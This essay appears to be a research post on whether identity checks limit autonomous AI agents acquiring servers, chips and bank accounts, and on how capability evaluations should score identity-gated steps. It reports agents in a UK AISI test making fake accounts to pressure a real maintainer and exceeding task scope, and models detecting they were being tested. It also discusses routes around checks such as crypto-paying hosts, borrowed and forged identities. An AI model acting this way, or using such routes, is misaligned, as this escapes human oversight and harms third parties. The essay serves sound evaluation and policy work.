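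Replying to a third reader, the essayist put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20% and said that few companies sold models good enough for this, so those companies could cut such agents off. The point about suppliers was stronger in March than it is now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best downloadable model is about three months behind the best closed ones. Any company with enough chips can host a downloadable model, so an agent banned by one supplier can switch to another.

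A former AISI researcher pointed out that RepliBench tests copying weights separately from obtaining computing power and money. An agent made of text files mainly needs computing power and money, and the leading models did best on the tests of obtaining them.

### How the barrier changes with the amount sought

The table gives rough estimates for an agent with cryptocurrency but no legal identity. The figures for advanced chips assume Nvidia H100s at $2.50 per chip per hour.

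| Resource | Approximate cost | Can an agent get it without identity? |
|---|---|---|
| One small server | Free to $20 a month | Usually, from a free plan or a host that accepts cryptocurrency |
| Hosted model for one agent | $24 to $130 a day | Often, through resellers; less often from the leading developers |
| 16 advanced chips, to run its own large model | About $1,000 a day | Sometimes, in small lots from rental marketplaces |
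| 1,000 advanced chips in one cluster | About $60,000 a day | Very unlikely |

Identity checks are hardly a barrier to getting a small server. Some free plans ask for a payment card, but an agent can look for one that doesn't. Requirements for access to AI models vary more. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, accepts cryptocurrency, according to Qu and colleagues. But in 2025 OpenAI began requiring government identification from developers who want to use some of its most advanced models.

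An agent that runs its own model instead of using a hosted one needs enough memory for the weights. A terabyte of weights fits on 16 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. Money is probably a bigger obstacle here than identity, since these GPUs cost $1,000 a day, far more than any agent in these studies has earned. A smaller or compressed model would cost less but probably be less capable.

Both barriers are high for a large cluster. Renting 1,000 chips for one day costs more than all of Hodge's likely agents together spend through x402 in five months. Companies usually sell this much capacity under a negotiated contract, and they want a customer whose credit they can check and whom they can sue. Export rules also apply to large customers.

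An agent with enough money could try to avoid such a contract by renting 125 machines with eight chips each from different hosts. This would work fairly well for running many separate copies of a model, which need little communication with each other, but much less well for training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections, usually within one building. Xu proposes a market in which owners of chips register them on a blockchain and agents bid for time from their own wallets. That would make small numbers of chips easier to get but would not provide the fast connections needed for training. Identity checks are therefore a weak barrier to an agent that only wants to keep running, but a much stronger one if it wants to train a more capable successor.

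## How should a test score a step that needs a real person's identity?

An evaluator can't find out whether an agent could open a bank account under a false name by letting it try, because giving a bank false details to get an account is generally unlawful. The attempt would also burden people outside the test. Bank staff would have to investigate a customer who doesn't exist, and if the agent used a real person's details, that person might spend months correcting their credit file.

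Live tests can burden outsiders even when nobody planned it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers the July cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. The institute had given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the task. GitHub, which hosted the maintainer's project, confirmed that some of these actions broke its terms of service. The institute now requires its evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

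The usual alternative is to simulate the check, but a simulated check may be easier to pass than a real one. Evaluators therefore have to choose between imperfect designs, and their choice can change the score more than switching models does.

### Five designs

Suppose an agent has to open a cloud account to run a program on a rented server. The simplest design is to record a failure when the agent reaches the sign-up form. The score is then the share of runs in which the agent finishes by a route that needs nobody's identity, which may well be zero. A reader can easily mistake that zero for evidence that the agent is incapable, when the test never reached the later steps.

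An impassable step can also distort the agent's behaviour. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. A test with an impassable step is safer to run without a live internet connection.

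METR's (2024) guidelines for testing dangerous abilities treat some failures in nearly the opposite way. They call a failure "spurious" if it is easy to fix and unrelated to the model's underlying ability. Examples include ethical refusals and failures caused by a website blocking visitors who behave like bots. The evaluator may fix the problem and rerun the task, work around it and continue, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, stay in the score. A missing legal identity fits neither group well. The check is meant to keep out applicants without one, so the failure isn't a flaw in the test, but it doesn't show a gap in the model's skills either. Counting the run as a success would be a mistake unless the evaluator discloses this prominently with the score.

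In the second design, the evaluator opens the account and gives the agent the login. The score then measures how often the agent succeeds after somebody has vouched for it. METR's 2023 pilot did this for most of its tasks, and the agent in its phishing task received an email account and a debit card. Kinniment and colleagues wanted varied measurements that would not all "change abruptly when individual capabilities improved". If all twelve tasks had started with a sign-up page, an agent that was bad at sign-up pages would have failed them all, and a small improvement in that skill could have raised every score at once.

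Readers may forget that the evaluator supplied the account. The account may also be better than any the agent could have obtained, because it has a working card and the right permissions, and no fraud team is about to close it.

A simulated check measures only how often the agent passes that simulation. Evaluators can at least look for gross errors in the simulation by testing it with applicants whose results they already know. Real people with genuine documents should nearly always pass, and an agent that does nothing should always fail. Yet Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites research in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark.

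A human can also play the verifier, as METR's overseers did when they answered phishing emails for the target. Someone with experience of bank compliance could read the agent's application, ask why the address belongs to a mail-forwarding company, and decide whether to open the account. The score is how often the agent persuades them. A person can follow up on an odd answer better than most scripted checks can, but they also know it is a test. They may reject everything because they expect a fake, or approve a doubtful case because no money is at stake. Mixing in genuine applications, without telling the verifier which are which, would reveal both biases.

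It would also help to have two people judge the same applications, and to report how often they agree after correcting for chance. Many evaluations of agents omit this. Caban examined 55 papers and found that 26 reported no such statistic. He chose the papers to illustrate common problems, so the share elsewhere may differ.

In the last design, the evaluator stops the run at the identity check, scores the steps before it, and then starts new runs from a prepared state just after it. This gives separate success rates for the steps before and after the check. Unlike when the evaluator supplies an account, the new runs aren't affected by the agent's earlier mistakes, such as setting up a payment method wrongly.

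Multiplying the separate rates gives an estimate for the whole task. With *n* steps, the estimate is

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step *n*, given all earlier steps)

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of estimate with the actual success rate on ten tasks. When agents had to pass every step in order, the estimate worked well, and the actual rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When only the final answer was graded, the estimate was consistently too low, and the actual rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, because the agents had found routes that the chosen steps didn't cover. Someone renting a server has several such routes, including free plans and hosts that accept cryptocurrency, so multiplying the rates along one route may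 underestimate what an agent can do.

### One agent, five scores

Suppose we somehow knew an agent's true success rate at each of five steps, given that it had completed the ones before:

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Make a workable plan | 0.95 |
| Arrange payment | 0.90 |
| Open a cloud account | 0.05 |
| Deploy the program | 0.80 |
| Keep it running | 0.70 |

Its chance of completing the whole task is

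0.95 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%

If the evaluator supplies the account, the 0.05 becomes 1 and the chance rises to about 48%. This agent's results under each of the five designs would be as follows, using invented pass rates for the simulated check and the human verifier.

| Design | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Count the step as failed | 0% |
| Supply the account | 48% |
| Simulate the check (the agent passes 60% of the time) | 29% |
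| Human verifier (the agent passes 10% of the time) | 5% |
| Stop at the gate and restart after it | 85.5% before the gate, 56% after it |

The 2.4% is the best description of what this agent would achieve today, but it doesn't distinguish a capable agent with one obstacle from a mediocre one. An agent with a success rate of about 47% at every step would also score 2.4%. Suppose a hosting company stops asking for identification, so both agents can always get an account. The mediocre agent's score roughly doubles to 5%. The first agent's score rises twentyfold, from 2.4% to 48%, because its chance of getting an account goes from 5% to 100%. This happens without any change to the model, and an evaluator who had published only the 2.4% would have given no warning of it.

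The 48% alone is just as ambiguous, because it would be the same if the agent could open an account 95% of the time. The agent's unaided score would then be 45%, and the agent would already be a serious concern.

Something similar happened with two real models. Järviniemi and colleagues placed models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded whether they tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both did so in 0% of runs. But when GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If the obstacles disappeared, one would expect GPT-5.5's rate to rise more. (Recent Claude models also suspected more often that they were in a test of their behaviour, which may partly explain their restraint.)

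Small samples make the unaided score even less informative. In 40 unaided runs, the agent in the example has a 38% chance of never succeeding, and on average fewer than two runs would reach deployment. If testers supply the account, they can measure the last two steps with fewer runs.

The twentyfold figure assumes that the agent would do equally well on those two steps with any account. A provider may close an account that the agent got with forged documents, a risk that an evaluator's account would not face. If this risk halved the chance of keeping the program running, the unaided score would be 1.2%, and an agent with a legitimate account would score 40 times as high.

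### What to report

Evaluators can avoid most of these misreadings by publishing a few more lines. The table shows example lines for the same agent, with invented counts.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| End-to-end rate | 24 of 1,000 runs (2.4%), with one application and up to $50 of model use per run |
| Conditional success rates | Plan 950/1,000; payment 855/950; account 43/855. With the account supplied: deploy 80/100; keep running for 30 days 56/80 |
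| Type of check | Simulated identity check with commercial document and face software and invented credit records, November 2026 |
| Attempts and refusals at the check | 285 attempts, 570 refusals |
| Human help | None in the 1,000 runs; the evaluator opened the account in the other 100 |
| Routes allowed | One cloud company; no free plans, cryptocurrency or hired people |

The entry should list the end-to-end rate first, because it includes everything that goes wrong between steps, and give the budget beside it. METR (2026) notes that evaluators usually compare agents at a fixed level of spending, which becomes less useful if the agents' scores keep rising as they spend more. The entry should also name the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with one scaffold and 78%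 with another on a benchmark in which agents reproduce scientific results.

A conditional success rate is the share of runs that succeed, counting only those in which the agent passed the earlier step or the evaluator completed it for the agent. These rates show where the agent stops, and therefore what would happen if one barrier were removed. Evaluators should report counts as well as percentages, because 43 successes in 855 runs give a much more precise estimate than one in 20, although both rates are about 5%.

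The counts also help a reader judge what a run of failures implies about an agent that keeps trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) considered a record of ten failures and no successes at each of four steps. They asked how many attempts, each being one try at one step, an agent could make before this record no longer guaranteed, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent's chance of completing the task was at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps each step it has passed.

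Renting a server is closer to the second case, because a cloud account normally stays open when a deployment fails. The same clean record is therefore much less reassuring than it would be for a task where every mistake means starting again. Even the figure of 10 depends on untested assumptions, including that there is no other route to the goal and that the agent does no better in the real world than from the prepared states.

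Naming the type of check keeps readers from mistaking a CAPTCHA for a passport check. Song and colleagues complain that many evaluations treat verification as an incidental obstacle in a web task or measure only how often agents recognise the right pictures.

Refusals matter because somebody may be able to remove them. In the example, the agent passed 43 of 855 checks (5%), which was 15% of the checks it attempted. If a version without refusals passed the other 570 at the same rate, the end-to-end rate would be about 7%.

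Human help is best described in words, because attempts to turn it into a number have worked badly. In one method, an expert chooses among several actions that the agent proposes, and the estimated chance of success is reduced according to how low the agent ranked the chosen actions. Choosing the action in position *i* multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Even if the expert always picks the agent's first choice, the estimate halves each time and falls to about 3% after five choices, however good the agent is. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were always too low and bore little relation to actual success rates.

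Readers can use the list of permitted routes to judge how much of the agent's ability the test could have detected. Mythos 5 got its account on PyPI by finding an email provider that didn't ask for a phone number, so a test that specified the provider would have recorded a failure. Evaluators should also check whether one run helped another. In the July incident, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators should group a run that uses a leftover account with the runs in which the account was supplied.

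### Can a simulated check give a valid score?

A score depends on the date of the test as well as on the model. The CORE-Bench post points out that tasks on the open web get harder as more sites add CAPTCHAs. An imitation, by contrast, stays the same while real banks buy better software or loosen their rules. Retesting an older model on the same day as the new one helps to separate changes in the site from differences between the models. If last year's model has dropped from 40% to 20% on a live site and the new model scores 40%, the new model is better, even though it only matches the older model's original score.

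Better agents can also expose mistakes in the grading. After the change of scaffold, corrections to the CORE-Bench grading raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%, partly because it had solved some tasks by valid methods that the designers hadn't expected. A grader that checks for one particular sign-up page would likewise wrongly fail an agent that found a legitimate reseller.

A model may also detect that the bank isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs on their simulated challenges, its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other six models. The researchers left Astra out of some of their analysis for this reason.

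The score could rise or fall, since an agent may lie more freely in a simulation but refuse if it suspects a test of its honesty. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* mentions evidence for the first possibility. Measured sabotage by agents built on Google's Gemini fell to almost nothing when their surroundings were more realistic and they had fewer nudges to misbehave.

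Better simulations can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared ordinary evaluations with simulations modelled on a product's real traffic. On three measures of whether models recognise a test, the simulations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic, while ordinary evaluations were much further off. An evaluator could start with a record of an agent doing a real errand and switch to a simulation only when the identity form appears.

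That may not be enough, because the task itself can look suspicious. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment from awareness that comes from the task. An agent that has no passport and has to open a bank account may guess that it is being tested, even if the bank's website is convincing.

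The choice of simulator also affects the score. Caban describes a study of shopping assistants in which success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. An error of that size would matter a great deal at a step that agents rarely pass. If a lenient simulator let the agent in the example through 14% of the time instead of 5%, the end-to-end rate would rise from 2.4% to 6.7%.

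Partial credit also causes confusion. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) makes a reasonable case for it in hacking challenges, where an agent may find a password and get into a machine without finishing the task. A pass-or-fail score would hide that progress. The benchmark awards a point for each checkpoint, and the checkpoints come in a fixed order because each challenge has a single route.

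In the example, however, partial credit makes the agent look far more dangerous than it is. The average unaided run completes 1.9 of the five steps, which gives a score of 38%. Averaging the five success rates gives 68%. Neither figure is the probability of any outcome, and an agent without an account can't get a server, however good its plan. In METR's pilot, an agent asked for the ten most-read BBC stories earned "partially completed" for any correct headline from the home page.

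An agent may also collect points without getting any closer to the goal. *PartHackBench* (2026) tests scoring methods for this weakness. A language model writes versions of a run that make the same real progress but are designed to score higher. It produced usable versions for 15 of 18 tasks. A sound scoring method would give the original and rewritten runs the same score. Partial credit is useful for tracking improvement between models, as long as nobody reads it as a probability of success.

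### Should safety thresholds assume that someone will supply the identity?

AI developers and governments use thresholds of measured ability at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. Whether the agent in the example crosses a threshold of, say, 20% depends on whether the test supplies the account.

The argument for supplying an identity is that whoever is running the agent might be able to provide one. Kinniment and colleagues' threshold for autonomous replication does not require an agent to be able to steal its own weights, because they wanted it to cover cases where someone else had leaked or stolen them. Similarly, a criminal who has a stolen model can presumably also provide a company account, and an agent with access to its user's cloud account may be able to use it without asking.

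Timing is another reason to score these steps cautiously. A developer may need months to build new safeguards, but an identity check can disappear as soon as a hosting company changes its sign-up form, and the developer might not hear about it. Also, because one account can serve many runs, a check that stops 95% of attempts prevents less than 95% of the possible harm.

Supplying the account also makes failure more informative. METR chose tasks that were easier than surviving in the wild, so that an agent capable of surviving there should pass most of them. An agent that can't keep a server running when given an account almost certainly couldn't do so without one, but success is much weaker evidence that the agent could manage on its own.

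The opposing argument starts from that last point. The UK AI Security Institute judged models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, even though two had scored over 60% on its simplified tasks. A 50% threshold on those tasks would have required emergency measures against something the institute didn't expect to happen. Unnecessary measures cost money and delay useful products, and after a few false alarms people may stop taking the threshold seriously.

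Critics can also ask why an evaluator should supply the identity and nothing else. An evaluator who also supplies the payment method gets 53% in the example. Supplying customers would remove the obstacle that defeated the Bottleneck Labs agents. Eventually the test measures only server administration, an ordinary and mostly harmless skill. And if a person knowingly supplies the identity, the threat is human misuse, which is serious but calls for different safeguards than those needed for an agent that nobody controls.

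Much of the disagreement is about *q*, the chance that the agent has a usable account, by whatever route. The agent's overall chance of success is about 0.48 × *q*, where 0.48 is its chance of success once it has an account. This exceeds a 20% threshold when *q* is above about 0.42. A test can measure the 0.48 fairly well, and both sides could accept it while still disagreeing about *q*, which depends on banks, hosting companies and people willing to lend their names.

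For some threats, there isn't much uncertainty about *q*. If the agent's owner wants it to do harm, *q* is close to 1, so it is realistic for the test to supply the account. An ownerless agent that needs only one small server also has a high *q*, but *q* is far lower for one that needs a bank account or a thousand chips. A threshold that doesn't specify the threat and the resource will be too strict for some of these cases or too lax for others.

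When *q* is uncertain, the cautious assumption seems right for deciding when to prepare, because preparation is slow and a false alarm does fairly little harm. The unaided rate is a better guide for deciding when to withdraw a model or for telling the public how dangerous it is today. A developer could therefore set two thresholds: a lower one for starting work on safeguards, based on runs with the account supplied, and another for emergency measures, based on unaided runs. However, somebody would have to keep estimating *q* between tests of the model, which would be hard because developers have little access to the banks and hosting companies that know how many false applicants they catch.

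## Will legal identity remain a barrier to agents?

Legal identity is a serious barrier only if an agent would do much better without identity checks. That depends on whether the agent's owner has authorised it, how much it is trying to obtain, and the date. An agent's chance of getting a usable account will change as banks, lawmakers and fraudsters adapt, so an estimate that is sound in 2026 may be badly wrong by 2030.

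The table gives rough judgements. An agent without authority either has no owner or is doing something its owner would not allow.

| Agent and goal | Barrier at the end of 2027 | Barrier at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised; one small server | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Authorised; 1,000 advanced chips | Moderate, because the owner must satisfy the seller | Moderate |
| Without authority; one small server | Weak | Weak, unless hosting companies start identifying small customers |
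| Without authority; a bank account | Fairly strong | Uncertain, and strongest where banks insist on signed documents |
| Without authority; 1,000 advanced chips | Very strong | Strong |

An authorised agent relies on checks that its owner has already passed, and that is unlikely to change by 2030. An agent that misuses its owner's connected accounts also benefits from those checks, so the judgements for unauthorised agents assume that they have no such account. The date matters most for bank accounts, because Europe's new rules start to apply in July 2027 and will take years to reach every customer.

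### Why the barrier might last

The argument that legal identity will remain a barrier starts with liability. A company that rents out 1,000 chips on credit wants someone it can sue if the bill goes unpaid, and making a model more capable doesn't make it easier to sue. A company with no human owner would also have the same trouble opening an account under the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation as at an American bank. The regulation's official text on EUR-Lex requires a bank that can't find a beneficial owner to record this and verify the identity of the company's senior managers.

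However, many sellers don't need anyone to be liable. A hosting company that collects $10 in advance for a month of server use risks very little, and can switch the server off if someone complains. The argument from liability is therefore strong for loans and large contracts but weak for small prepaid purchases.

The law could also change. Qu and colleagues discuss giving self-sustaining agents a limited legal personality, so that a court could fine them or make them carry insurance. Their reason is that a victim needs to claim against something that holds assets. They also worry that people would use such agents to escape blame, and would keep anyone who enabled or profited from an agent liable too. Courts would still need some way to tell which agent owned which assets, so agents might still have to pass an identity check, though a different one from today's.

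The second premise is that regulators can tighten the rules, and in Europe they are doing so. From 10 July 2027, the regulation will require banks and crypto companies to identify each customer with an identity document or an electronic ID that meets EU security standards. It will also forbid them to keep anonymous accounts, including crypto accounts, or accounts that use privacy coins to hide transactions.

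AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, is drafting the detailed standards. In Principle's *Remote onboarding of new customers*, an analysis from a Polish law firm, explains that the draft makes electronic ID the default for remote applicants. A bank could use a video check only if the electronic ID was unavailable or the applicant could not reasonably be expected to provide it, and the bank would have to be able to justify this to its supervisor. It would also have to stop the session automatically if it doubted the applicant's identity. AMLA planned to send a revised draft to the European Commission in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS*.

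The United States is considering a narrower change, a rule that would make stablecoin issuers run customer identification programs (Better Identity Coalition, *Comments to FinCEN, OCC, FRS, FDIC and NCUA Proposed Rule*, 2026). The rule might not affect an agent that receives its coins from a client and never deals with the issuer.

Relying on regulators has a weakness, because each rule covers only certain firms and agents can look for others. The EU's anti-money laundering regulation does not require ordinary hosting companies to check identities. Digital Watch's *EU introduces updated crypto anti-money laundering framework for 2027* notes that it also does not require identity checks for direct transfers between self-hosted wallets. An agent could still pay a hosting company that way.

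New rules also take effect slowly. EU lawmakers signed the regulation in May 2024, more than three years before it applies. AMLA doesn't expect banks to have updated all their existing customers' files by July 2027, and the regulation allows up to five years between updates for customers who aren't high-risk. An account opened for an agent just before the deadline might therefore escape the new requirements for years, although the bank would still monitor its transactions. Banks are also pressing for fewer checks in some cases. In its May comments on the draft standards, the EBF (2026), which represents European banks, asked AMLA not to make banks unnecessarily re-verify customers whose identity they have already established.

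The third premise concerns signed credentials, which a forger can't imitate with a better picture. American banks have had clearer guidance on these credentials since 8 September 2026, when the OCC, a federal bank regulator, issued the notice *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*, issued jointly with the banking regulators, confirms that a bank may accept a mobile driving licence to verify a customer, even remotely. The bank must take into account any signs of fraud in the credential.

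But the American rules neither require nor prohibit these credentials, and EU law forbids any company to make the digital identity wallet a condition of service, so forgers can keep applying with photographs. The draft EU standards would narrow this gap by making banks justify their video checks, but they don't define when a bank "cannot reasonably" expect an electronic ID. A lenient bank might therefore accept many applicants by video.

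The wallet is also late. Daily Baltic reports that it is now likely to arrive in the first half of 2027, and banks won't in practice have to accept it until December 2027. Some wallets may not contain the holder's address, which the draft standards require, so banks would have to get it another way. For these reasons, signed credentials will probably do little to stop agents by the end of 2027 but could do much more by 2030. Even then, they won't stop a person from unlocking their own phone and opening an account for an agent.

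### Why it might erode

People who expect the barrier to erode can point to how quickly delegation to agents is becoming routine. Gordon cites a McKinsey projection from January 2026 that agents could orchestrate as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending worldwide by 2030. If banks and shops routinely deal with agents, they can no longer treat automation as a warning sign, and an agent without authority could hide among millions of legitimate ones.

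Delegation could also strengthen the identity barrier. If every legitimate agent carried proof of who had sent it, such as a signed mandate, an agent without that proof would stand out. This would depend on common standards and on shops being willing to turn away agents that don't meet them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began work on standards for agent identity in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking agents to specific users and logging what they do. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November. In October NIST also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026),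 part of a series on the same subject.

This work won't help a shop deal with an unknown agent for some time. The first NIST project covers agents inside organisations, where the employer can see and control the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources, which matter most here, for possible later work.

Internet standards engineers are working on the problem too. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes several sessions on agent identity and delegation at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Flanagan observes that much of the discussion wasn't new, because the standards community has worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades. That long history is a reason to doubt that a complete answer will be in wide use by the end of 2027.

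The EU regulation leaves a related gap because it requires banks to identify "any person purporting to act on behalf of the customer", and an agent is not a person. A bank would apparently have to identify the customer and any human representative, but not the software sending the instructions.

The barrier may also erode because checks vary between countries and an agent can apply anywhere without travelling. The EU lists countries with serious weaknesses in their anti-money-laundering systems, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in this area, keeps a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

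An account in one of these countries may be less useful than it looks, because banks elsewhere know about these countries' weaknesses. eucrim's *The EU's New AML Single Rulebook Regulation* explains that EU firms should apply extra checks tailored to each grey-listed country's weaknesses when dealing with people or companies established there. Firms that process card payments for European merchants will also have to refuse anonymous prepaid cards from outside the EU, unless the detailed standards exempt low-risk ones. But an agent that can use a server anywhere can rent one from a merchant outside Europe. Uneven rules therefore help an agent seeking a small server much more than one that needs an account at a major European bank.

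Checks also vary between banks in the same country. American Banker's *Solo pilots bank-fintech data sharing while Treasury watches* describes an American pilot testing whether banks can rely on each other's checks. One institution checks a customer's identity and reports each step to Solo Network, the company running the pilot. Solo audits the work and issues a certificate. When the customer applies to a second bank, Solo compares the earlier checks with that bank's policy. If they were at least as strict, the second bank only has to confirm that the applicant is the same person.

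Eleven sponsor banks, which provide the accounts behind other companies' financial apps, have joined Solo's network. The Treasury is observing the pilot but hasn't endorsed it. Solo promises to cover certain legal losses if a bank relies on a certificate in good faith. Each receiving bank still makes its own compliance decision, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Target Repeat Checks That Drive Customers Away* (2026).

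Reuse could help an agent, because a forged identity that fooled one bank might open accounts at several others with no further document check. But Solo's members also share lists of confirmed fraud and known bad actors, so one failed forgery could lead other members to reject later applications. The result will depend on how good the first check is and how quickly members correct a mistake. If Solo revoked a certificate, for example, every bank that had relied on it would need to know.

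The remaining argument is that an agent needs only one open route. Qu and colleagues write that centralised control by cloud providers, platforms or governments "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across companies and countries. This is probably right, but prevalence matters a great deal, since ten such agents are a much smaller problem than ten million. They reply that even rare agents could matter, as early computer viruses and botnets did. The comparison is fair for agents that can copy themselves easily, but less so for one that depends on a single borrowed bank account.

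### What closing one route achieves

An invented example shows how several mediocre routes can add up. Suppose an agent without authority wants a small server and can try three routes. It succeeds with forged documents 10% of the time, with an identity borrowed from someone else 30% of the time, and through services that ask for no identity 40% of the time. If the routes are independent, its chance of succeeding by at least one of them is

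1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.622, or about 62%

| Routes closed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Forged documents | 58% |
| Borrowed identity | 46% |
| Identity-free services | 37% |
| Forged documents and borrowed identity | 40% |
| Forged documents and identity-free services | 30% |
| Borrowed identity and identity-free services | 10% |

Perfect protection against forgery lowers the total by only about four percentage points, because an agent that can't use a forgery can often succeed another way. Closing the identity-free route lowers it by 25 points. If these numbers were roughly right, regulators worried about agents acquiring small servers would achieve more by persuading hosting companies to identify their customers than by improving passport checks at banks.

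The priorities change for 1,000 advanced chips, because an agent would have almost no chance of getting that many without passing an identity check. If forged and borrowed identities each worked 1% of the time, the agent's total chance of success would be about 2%, and blocking either method would halve it.

Independence is a convenient assumption, but it is probably false. A capable agent is likely to be better than a weak one at all three routes. Suppose half of all agents are incapable and always fail, while the others succeed at 20%, 60% and 80%. The average for each route is the same as before, but the chance that an agent picked at random succeeds somewhere is now

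0.5 × [1 − (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2)] = 0.468, or about 47%

The total could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how much the routes overlap. It is 40% if the other routes work only in cases where the identity-free route also works, and 80% if no two routes work in the same case.

Money from one route may also fund another. For example, an agent might need cryptocurrency to hire the person whose identity it borrows. If closing the identity-free route also cut off that money, and the borrowed route fell from 30% to 10% as a result, the total would drop to 19% instead of 37%. But an agent that finds one route closed may put more effort into the others, in which case closing it would lower the total by less than the table suggests.

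### Published forecasts

No named researcher seems to have published a probability that identity checks will still stop an unauthorised agent in 2027 or 2030. Qu and colleagues call self-sustaining agents a "near-term possibility" but give no date or probability. They accept that the difficulty of making a profit may delay such agents, but say an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time. McKinsey's $5 trillion forecast is for agents that shop for people, so it could come true even if no agent gets past an identity check on its own.

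A forecast would be easier to judge if it named an event, such as a bank or the police publicly confirming that an agent, with no human helping it, opened a bank account under a false identity and kept it for 30 days. A reasonable guess might be a 10% chance of this by the end of 2027 and 35% by the end of 2030. The weakest document and face checks already accept many fakes, which is a reason to guess higher. But few agents run without an owner, and a bank that discovered the false identity might never learn that the customer was software, or might prefer not to announce it. The chance that an agent does this unnoticed is presumably higher.

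### What stricter checks would cost

Governments could strengthen the barrier by requiring more proof of identity from everyone, but most of those affected would be ordinary customers. Suppose a bank receives a million genuine applications a year and adopts a stricter check that wrongly rejects an additional 1% of them, or 10,000 people. If the check also stops 20 agents, the bank turns away 500 genuine customers for each agent it stops. The check would also stop human fraudsters, which might justify it, but stopping agents would hardly be enough on its own.

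The people turned away would disproportionately be those with no passport, no permanent address or no recent phone. The EU regulation makes some allowance for them. A person legally resident in the EU who has no fixed home can give a postal address, and banks must record refugee status or statelessness where it applies. AMLA and the European Banking Authority must also issue guidelines by 10 July 2027 on customers affected by "de-risking", in which banks drop whole groups they consider too risky. If an automated system rejects someone, the regulation requires meaningful human involvement in the decision and gives the applicant a right to challenge it.

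Stricter checks also leave more personal data in more places. EU firms must generally keep the documents they collect until five years after the customer leaves or the firm refuses the applicant. They may keep a reference instead of a copy if they can immediately produce the information for the authorities. Someone who applies to four banks and joins one could have identity records at all four for years.

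Thieves who steal such records can use them to impersonate people, so a new check can weaken other checks. In the invented example, suppose every hosting company starts collecting passports. This closes the identity-free route, but leaked copies raise the success rate of forgeries from 10% to 20%. The agent's total chance falls to 44%, whereas it would fall to 37% if nothing leaked.

Signed credentials reduce this problem, because a thief who copies the data doesn't get the key stored in the phone. The EU wallet also lets people share only some of their details, and companies that accept it must register in advance which details they will request. A hosting company might need only proof that a real person is responsible for the server, as long as a court could get the person's name if something went wrong.

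Identifying agents also reduces privacy, and Flanagan asks what identification means for the people the agents act for. Someone who uses an agent to compare treatments for an illness may not want every clinic to know who they are. A company that rents out servers has more reason to require a name than a site that only provides information, which has little need for one.

### Signs that would change the forecast

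The table lists developments that outsiders could observe, with a threshold for each. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but setting them in advance makes it harder to explain away unexpected results.

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | Threshold | Effect on the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rules for hosting companies | No general duty to identify small customers in the US or EU | A law in force in either that covers servers costing under $20 a month | Stronger |
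| Electronic ID at EU banks | Most countries have not launched a wallet | Half of new remote customers use an electronic ID by the end of 2029 | Stronger |
| US government tests of document checkers | Two of seven met the minimum standard for catching fakes | Six of seven, against current image generators | Stronger |
| Money-mule accounts that British firms report to the shared fraud database | 37% | 80% | Stronger |
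| Agents opening bank accounts under false identities without human help | No well-documented case | Three confirmed cases at different banks | Weaker |
| Spending by likely agents through x402 | $5,000 to $11,000 a month | $1 million a month | Weaker |
| Unaided success at a realistic simulated bank check | No comparable published rate | 20% in two independent tests | Weaker |
| Legal status of software | Cannot own property itself | One US state or EU country allows it without a responsible person or company | Weaker |

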